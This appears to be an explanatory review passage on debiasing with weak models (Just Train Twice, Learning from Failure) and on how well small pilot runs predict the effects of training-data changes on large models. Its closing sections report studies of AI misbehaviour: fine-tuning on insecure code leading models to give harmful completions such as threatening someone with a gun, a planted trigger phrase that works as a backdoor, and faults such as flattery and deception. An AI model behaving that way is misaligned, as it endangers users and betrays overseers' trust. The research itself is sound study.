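This raised accuracy from 57.7% to 68.4% on questions about pictures, where the usual answer to each type of question changes between training and testing. On HANS as a whole, it raised accuracy only from 61.0% to 64.4%. When Clark and colleagues used models of the same size for both roles, the results were consistently poor and often worse than with no correction. They also tried building the weak image model from the early layers of the main one. Branching off after the first block of layers helped, but it helped less after the second and did harm after the third.

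These results mean that a pilot suited to forecasting the full run is poorly suited to this method. A pilot that closely resembles the full run predicts it better, but it will also have learned more of the core feature, so training the full model against the pilot's answers would discourage it from learning the task.

### Two thousand examples, three passes

A full-sized model can also serve as the weak one if it sees very little data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, trained a copy of BERT-base three times over on 2,000 of MNLI's 392,000 examples. They then ran this copy on the remaining examples and recorded *p*, the probability it gave to the correct label. When they trained a fresh BERT, they multiplied each example's loss by

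weight = 1 − *p*

Training repeatedly on a small sample worked better than stopping an ordinary run early. A model stopped early had picked up the shortcuts but gave most of its answers a probability of only about 40%, so the weights assigned to the examples would have differed little. The sample size and number of passes were chosen without any conflict cases, by looking for a model that was right on 60% to 70% of unseen examples and more than 90% confident in most of its answers.

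In an invented example of the weighting, fog hides the background in 100 of 1,000 bird photographs, so a model that relies on the background classifies those 100 with low confidence.

| Photographs | Number | *p* | Weight | Share of total, unweighted | Share of total, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, background matches | 850 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 85% | 31% |
| Foggy, background matches | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% | 36% |
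| Background conflicts | 50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 5% | 33% |

The conflict cases go from 5% of the total weight to a third. The foggy photographs end up with a slightly larger share, although they do not contradict the shortcut. If the weak model had also learned to recognise birds and gave the conflict cases a *p* of 0.80, the conflict cases would get only 10% of the weight.

In the real experiment, weighting raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.6%, close to the 69.2% from a method designed specifically to counter word overlap. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. Utama and colleagues also trained ten weak models with different seeds and samples. One learned nothing. The other nine were right on 79% to 85% of the examples that a simple word-overlap rule could solve and on 56% to 59% of the rest, so different seeds nearly always led to this shortcut. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior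 to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) applies the same weighting rule to images, using a small network instead of a briefly trained one.

### What Just Train Twice actually flags

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler rule. They train a first model for a limited number of passes and collect its errors on the training set. They then train a second model of the same architecture, counting each of those examples λ times:

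loss = λ × (sum of losses on the first model's errors) + (sum of losses on all other examples)

On Waterbirds, the best settings were 60 passes for the first model and a λ of 100. The table compares this approach's worst-group accuracy with that of ordinary training, a related method called Learning from Failure, and the method that uses a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | With group labels |
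|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Liu and colleagues varied the first model's training between 20 and 100 passes over Waterbirds. The second model did well when the first had trained for 40 to 60 passes and worse outside that range. A first model trained too briefly makes uninformative errors, and one trained too long fits the exceptions and makes hardly any.

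By an estimate from Liu and colleagues' published figures, the first model got about 257 Waterbirds images wrong: 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. More than half were waterbirds on water, which a rule based on the background would get right. The method also missed over 60% of the landbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suggest that the waterbirds on water appear because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's success comes from balancing the classes. Replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group made almost no difference (86.0%).

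Some false alarms are unavoidable when conflict cases are rare. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a first model that follows the shortcut except for random lapses. If 5% of the examples are conflict cases and the model lapses 1% of the time, Bayes' theorem implies that 84% of its errors are conflict cases. If it lapses 5% of the time, only half are. False alarms may do little harm, however. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) used a different signal and flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as there were conflict cases, but still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, though with only one seed.

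### When the core feature is not much harder

All these methods assume that the weak model learns the shortcut well before the core feature. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) showed that the order depends on which feature is easier. Networks were trained on coloured digits in which colour and digit nearly always went together. A network trained to predict the digit scored 50.3% on a balanced test, compared with 96.4% after training on balanced data. A network trained to predict the colour scored 99.97%, so it had ignored the digit. When the core feature is the easier one, as in the colour task, the weak model has no shortcut to expose, but an equally trained strong model would probably not need correcting either.

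Their method trains a biased network and a final network side by side, and weights each example in the final network's training by

biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + final network's loss)

The first network is trained with a loss that keeps it biased by shrinking the gradient from examples it gets wrong. When 99.5% of the training digits had the expected colour, the method raised accuracy on conflict cases from 28.2% to 63.5%.

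The advantage can disappear when exceptions are more common. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the method with exceptions making up between 0.5% and 20% of the training data. On coloured digits, it raised accuracy on a balanced test from 34.6% to 62.0% when exceptions made up 0.5% of the data, but lowered it from 92.8% to 90.8% when they made up 20%. On Waterbirds and a dataset of faces, it did worse than ordinary training at every share. Their networks for these two datasets were not pretrained, which may explain why the Waterbirds result differs from that of Liu and colleagues.

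Theory suggests why the share of exceptions matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network learns the shortcut faster at first if

β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>

where β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α can be read as the share of examples that follow the shortcut. At 99.5%, the shortcut keeps 99% of its strength in this comparison. At 80%, it keeps only 60%, so a core feature of similar strength would be learned first.

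A biased network exposes a shortcut by misclassifying the examples where the shortcut fails, but it can stop making these errors as it trains. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) found that such networks gradually learn the core feature, and *Echoes* (2023) found that they overfit those examples.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested the assumption by building datasets in which they could set the difficulty of each feature. When the shortcut was much simpler, the errors of a briefly trained model identified the conflict cases well. When both features could be learned in gradual steps, the network learned them at the same time, and the examples flagged by Just Train Twice matched the true conflict cases poorly. Of all the examples in at least one of these two sets, fewer than half were in both, and giving the flagged examples more weight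 did not improve worst-group accuracy. The same happened with pairs of joined pictures in which the shortcut was harder than usual. They argue that the standard datasets favour these methods because their shortcuts are unusually simple, so success on Waterbirds or coloured digits is weak evidence that the methods work on subtler cues.

### Shortcuts the weak model cannot see

If a weak model has not learned a cue, such as the printed name of a coastal reserve, it can't identify exceptions to that cue, and the strong model can still use it. Clark and colleagues expect complex shortcuts to cause less trouble because models are less likely to learn them. That is less reassuring for a large model trained in full, because Huang and colleagues found that wide networks keep features that narrow ones lose.

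Suppressing the simple shortcut might push the strong model towards a subtler one, as happened with backgrounds and objects in UrbanCars. Utama and colleagues saw no sign of this when they tested their corrected models on four other datasets for the same task. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 3.0 points, whereas a correction aimed only at word overlap lowered it slightly on two of the datasets. But this test would not have detected a shortcut shared by all the datasets.

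A corrected model may still represent the shortcut. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that debiasing methods that use weak models make the shortcut easier to extract from the main model's internal activity.

### Tuning, and tests on newer models

Just Train Twice trains without group labels but needs them to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, below ordinary training in both cases. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough to choose the settings, but someone still has to know which shortcut to label. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) confirmed the problem on four datasets, finding that without subgroup labels for choosing the model, Just Train Twice improved on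 ordinary training only for handwritten digits.

Recent tests on large pretrained models are scarce. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still used ResNet-50 and BERT for its comparisons. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) used a vision transformer for its own method but copied the results for Just Train Twice and other methods from earlier papers where possible, so its comparison does not show how well those methods would work on the newer model.

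Large pretrained models still have shortcuts to correct. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on CLIP's features correctly classified only 38.7% of the worst group in UrbanCars. The paper's method, which does not use a weak model's errors, raised this to 81.2%. Few experiments have tested whether a small model's mistakes would expose the shortcuts of a model with billions of parameters. In the experiments with TinyBERT, the stronger model was only about 25 times as large as the weaker one.

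## How well do small pilot runs predict what a change of training data will do to a large model?

Removing a shortcut usually requires changing the training data, for example by adding photographs of waterbirds on land. A pilot should also predict how the full run will respond to such a change. The best evidence on this comes from language-model pretraining, where developers routinely use small models to choose between training sets. Ranking training sets by average loss usually gives much the same order for small models as for large ones. Fewer studies have tested whether the order also holds for behaviour on conflict cases, and their results are less consistent.

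### Ten training sets at two sizes

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained small language models (57 million parameters) and large ones (760 million) on ten training sets. Six sets were samples from sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific articles. The other four came from methods that select text by how useful it is, and one of these deliberately held the least useful text. The small models also trained on less text, so each small run used 175 times less compute than a large one.

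The researchers then measured every model's loss on six test sets. Training sets that gave the small models a low loss generally gave the large ones a low loss too, and the correlations were high. On two multiple-choice tests, this was true even though the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing.

Loss can show an improvement that accuracy misses, because it depends on the probability a model assigns to the right answer. Suppose a change of data raises that probability from 10% to 20%, while a wrong answer stays at 40%. The model still gets the question wrong, but its loss falls by 0.69. So if the developer records probabilities, a pilot that fails every conflict case might still show whether a change of data is helping.

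The small models were less reliable predictors when they had about 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute. The correlation stayed high on four test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering. An appendix describes the correlation at this difference in compute as still very strong and only slightly weaker on SQuAD, so it is unclear how large the drop was.

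Results for individual questions also depended on the test. The two model sizes agreed closely on most questions in HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely ending for a passage, but less closely on questions in SQuAD. A pilot can predict the average effect of a data change but still be wrong about particular questions.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often such predictions lead to the right choice. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at the largest size. With small models of 150 million parameters, this was true for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Results on some tests could be predicted with 100,000 times less compute, while results on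 others were hard to predict at any size. Extrapolating from several small sizes worked no better than using one small size with the same compute.

Developers also have to choose how much of each kind of text to use. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) used 512 training runs of 1-million-parameter models to predict how other mixtures would rank. The predicted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.975 with the actual ranking at 1 billion parameters. But the best mixture can change with model size. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), a mixture extrapolated from small runs to suit a 700-million-parameter model beat the one that was best at 200 million. The best share of counterexamples to a shortcut might also change with model size.

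### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example affects a particular prediction. A developer could use it to find the photographs that teach a network to rely on the background. Khaddaj and colleagues used a method that gives every training example a weight and predicts the loss on a test picture by adding up the weights:

predicted loss = sum of the weights of the examples in the training set

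For example, if two photographs of gulls at sea have weights of −0.02 and −0.03, removing both should raise the loss by 0.05. To test the weights, the researchers trained large image networks on random subsets of the data and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones.

On ImageNet, weights calculated from the largest network predicted the losses with a Spearman correlation of 0.21. Weights from networks up to 1,000 times smaller did nearly as well, with correlations of at least 0.19. Khaddaj and colleagues blame these low scores on current attribution methods and on randomness in training.

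In language models, the most influential examples may differ more between model sizes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the kinds of text most common in the most influential 5% of examples vary with model size. It also found that some changes in influence occur midway through training in larger models but later in smaller ones.

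Attribution can also target a shortcut directly. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) uses it to choose training data that improve worst-group accuracy. Someone still has to say which groups matter, because any imperfect classifier has zero accuracy on a group made up only of its mistakes. Khaddaj and colleagues tested ordinary pictures, so their result does not show whether a small network's weights would work as well for conflict cases.

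### A small change in learning rate can reverse the ranking

A pilot's ranking of training sets also depends on its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on two versions of a web-text collection, one with duplicates removed more strictly. The looser version gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate. Pilots usually use the same settings for every training set, whereas developers tune a full run's settings to the data they have chosen.

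To explain the reversal, Wang and colleagues consider a single training step with learning rate η. The change in test loss is approximately

−η*g* + ½η²*h*

The first-order term contains *g*, which measures how well the step's direction matches the direction that would lower the test loss. The second-order term contains *h*, which measures how the slope of the test loss changes along the step. If the slope changes quickly, a long step can overshoot.

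Suppose, with invented numbers, that training set A has *g* = 3 and *h* = 40, and training set B has *g* = 2 and *h* = 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A looks better because it lowers the loss by 0.028, compared with 0.0195 for B. The ranking reverses at a rate of 0.1, where A lowers the loss by 0.10 and B by 0.15. At very low rates the second-order term hardly matters, so the set with the larger *g* lowers the loss more.

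One recommendation is to train pilots at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This was tested on 23 training sets, with the large models tuned separately for each one. At standard rates, the training-set rankings from three small models had correlations below 0.75 with the ranking from a larger GPT-2. At low rates, all three correlations exceeded 0.92. The correlation between the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model rose above 0.95.

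Wang and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide random-feature model, trained at a low enough learning rate, ranks two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide one. Their experiments cover models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on each text only once.

Using a very low learning rate could make pilot runs less reliable for predicting shortcut learning, although the study did not test this. It keeps the weights close to their starting point, so the pilot may resemble the early part of an ordinary run, when networks tend to rely on the easiest features. According to Wang and colleagues, the first-order term also reflects how similar the training data are to the test data. If the test data contain the shortcut too, a training set with many counterexamples could rank lower because it is less similar to them.

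### What average loss leaves out

A data change can also greatly alter how much a model relies on a shortcut while barely changing its average accuracy. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025), networks trained on a small random subset of Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 40.5%. Equalizing the group sizes in the subset raised worst-group accuracy to 88.6%, but average accuracy rose only from 95.3% to 95.6%.

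Average loss barely reflects such differences because conflict cases are rare. If one test example in 1,000 is a conflict case, and a change of data lowers the loss on those examples from 3 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.002. By comparison, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, choosing a training set with a standard pilot could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25. Two training sets could therefore rank the same by average loss at every model size, even if their effects on a shortcut changed greatly with size. A related problem appeared in the earlier results for image-text models, where filtering the training data helped with one shortcut but not another.

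### Changing the pronouns

Some studies have made the same change to the training data of several language models and then tested the models directly for a shortcut. Two of these studies tested for the stereotype that links certain jobs with men or women. In the sentence "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", the meaning suggests that "she" is the developer, but a model that relies on stereotypes might choose the designer.

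*Pythia* (2023) introduced the model family of that name and repeated the last 7% of training for models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the same text but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. Models of every size then chose stereotyped pronouns less often. The effect was larger in larger models, and the largest of these switched from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. A small pilot would have predicted the direction of the change but not the overcorrection.

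Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a narrower change in OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, swapping pronouns only in documents that mentioned jobs for which the model had shown a bias. They measured bias as accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype minus accuracy on sentences that contradict it, which are true conflict cases. Bias fell at both sizes, but this time more in the smaller model.

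The two studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on how it changes with model size. The OLMo 2 comparison is uneven because the smaller model trained on the altered text for 500 steps, while the larger one trained on it for only 150, at an earlier stage. The smaller model also started out more biased, so its bias could fall further.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) made ten changes to the training data at once, in models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. One change planted a new cue by teaching the models to repeat their prompt whenever it contained a trigger phrase, and this worked even in the smallest model. Leaking test answers into the training data, however, raised scores more in larger models, and adding maths problems led to reasoning ability only in models with at least 546 million parameters. Bordt and Pawelczyk conclude that small models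 often show the effect of a data change, but that the effect generally grows with size.

### A side effect that small models mostly missed

New training data can also cause a problem that a small pilot does not show. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open language models on code with security flaws and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. They asked the models to complete sentences on unrelated subjects, such as what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. One model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while its counterpart trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. The insecure code fits both a narrow rule (write insecure code) and a broad one (be harmful), and the completions can show which one a model learned.

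The table shows how much more harmful the models became after training on insecure code than on secure code, on a ten-point scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
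| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 | None | None |

Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both seeds, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at about that size. The evidence for a sharp threshold is weak because the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a larger average effect than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Still, a single pilot with fewer than 100 billion parameters would probably not have shown the effect. A short run of a large model could also have missed it, because on average the models had learned 93% of the coding task before the harmful behaviour appeared.

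The size at which this happens also depends on the data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite James Chua and others (2025), who fine-tuned Qwen3 models on medical data. The 32-billion-parameter model was misaligned about 42% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model at most 9%.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that small runs alone can never establish that their results will hold at a larger scale, so at least some larger runs are needed to check. It also warns against testing a data change by fine-tuning a finished model when the real change would be made in pretraining. For instance, fine-tuning usually repeats its examples many times, so it exaggerates how much a model would memorise from seeing them once.

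Reading the training data may reveal problems that small models do not show. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 language models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 faults, such as flattery and deception. They then tried to predict which faults would increase in the five most capable models. In one method, they gave an AI forecaster the results from weaker models fine-tuned on the same data. In another, an AI system read the data and rated how strongly it encouraged each fault. The researchers then combined these ratings with how common the fault usually was and how often the model already showed it.

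The second method did better. Given one case where a fault had increased and one where it had not, it rated the first as more likely to show an increase about 80% of the time. The researchers had fitted this method to earlier results, while the first method relied on the forecaster's untrained judgement, so the comparison doesn't show that small models are uninformative. The choice of dataset also mattered more than the choice of model, so much of a dataset's effect seems to be shared between models. However, Chen and colleagues measured the faults with multiple-choice questions, and when they used the forecasts to filter training data, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.
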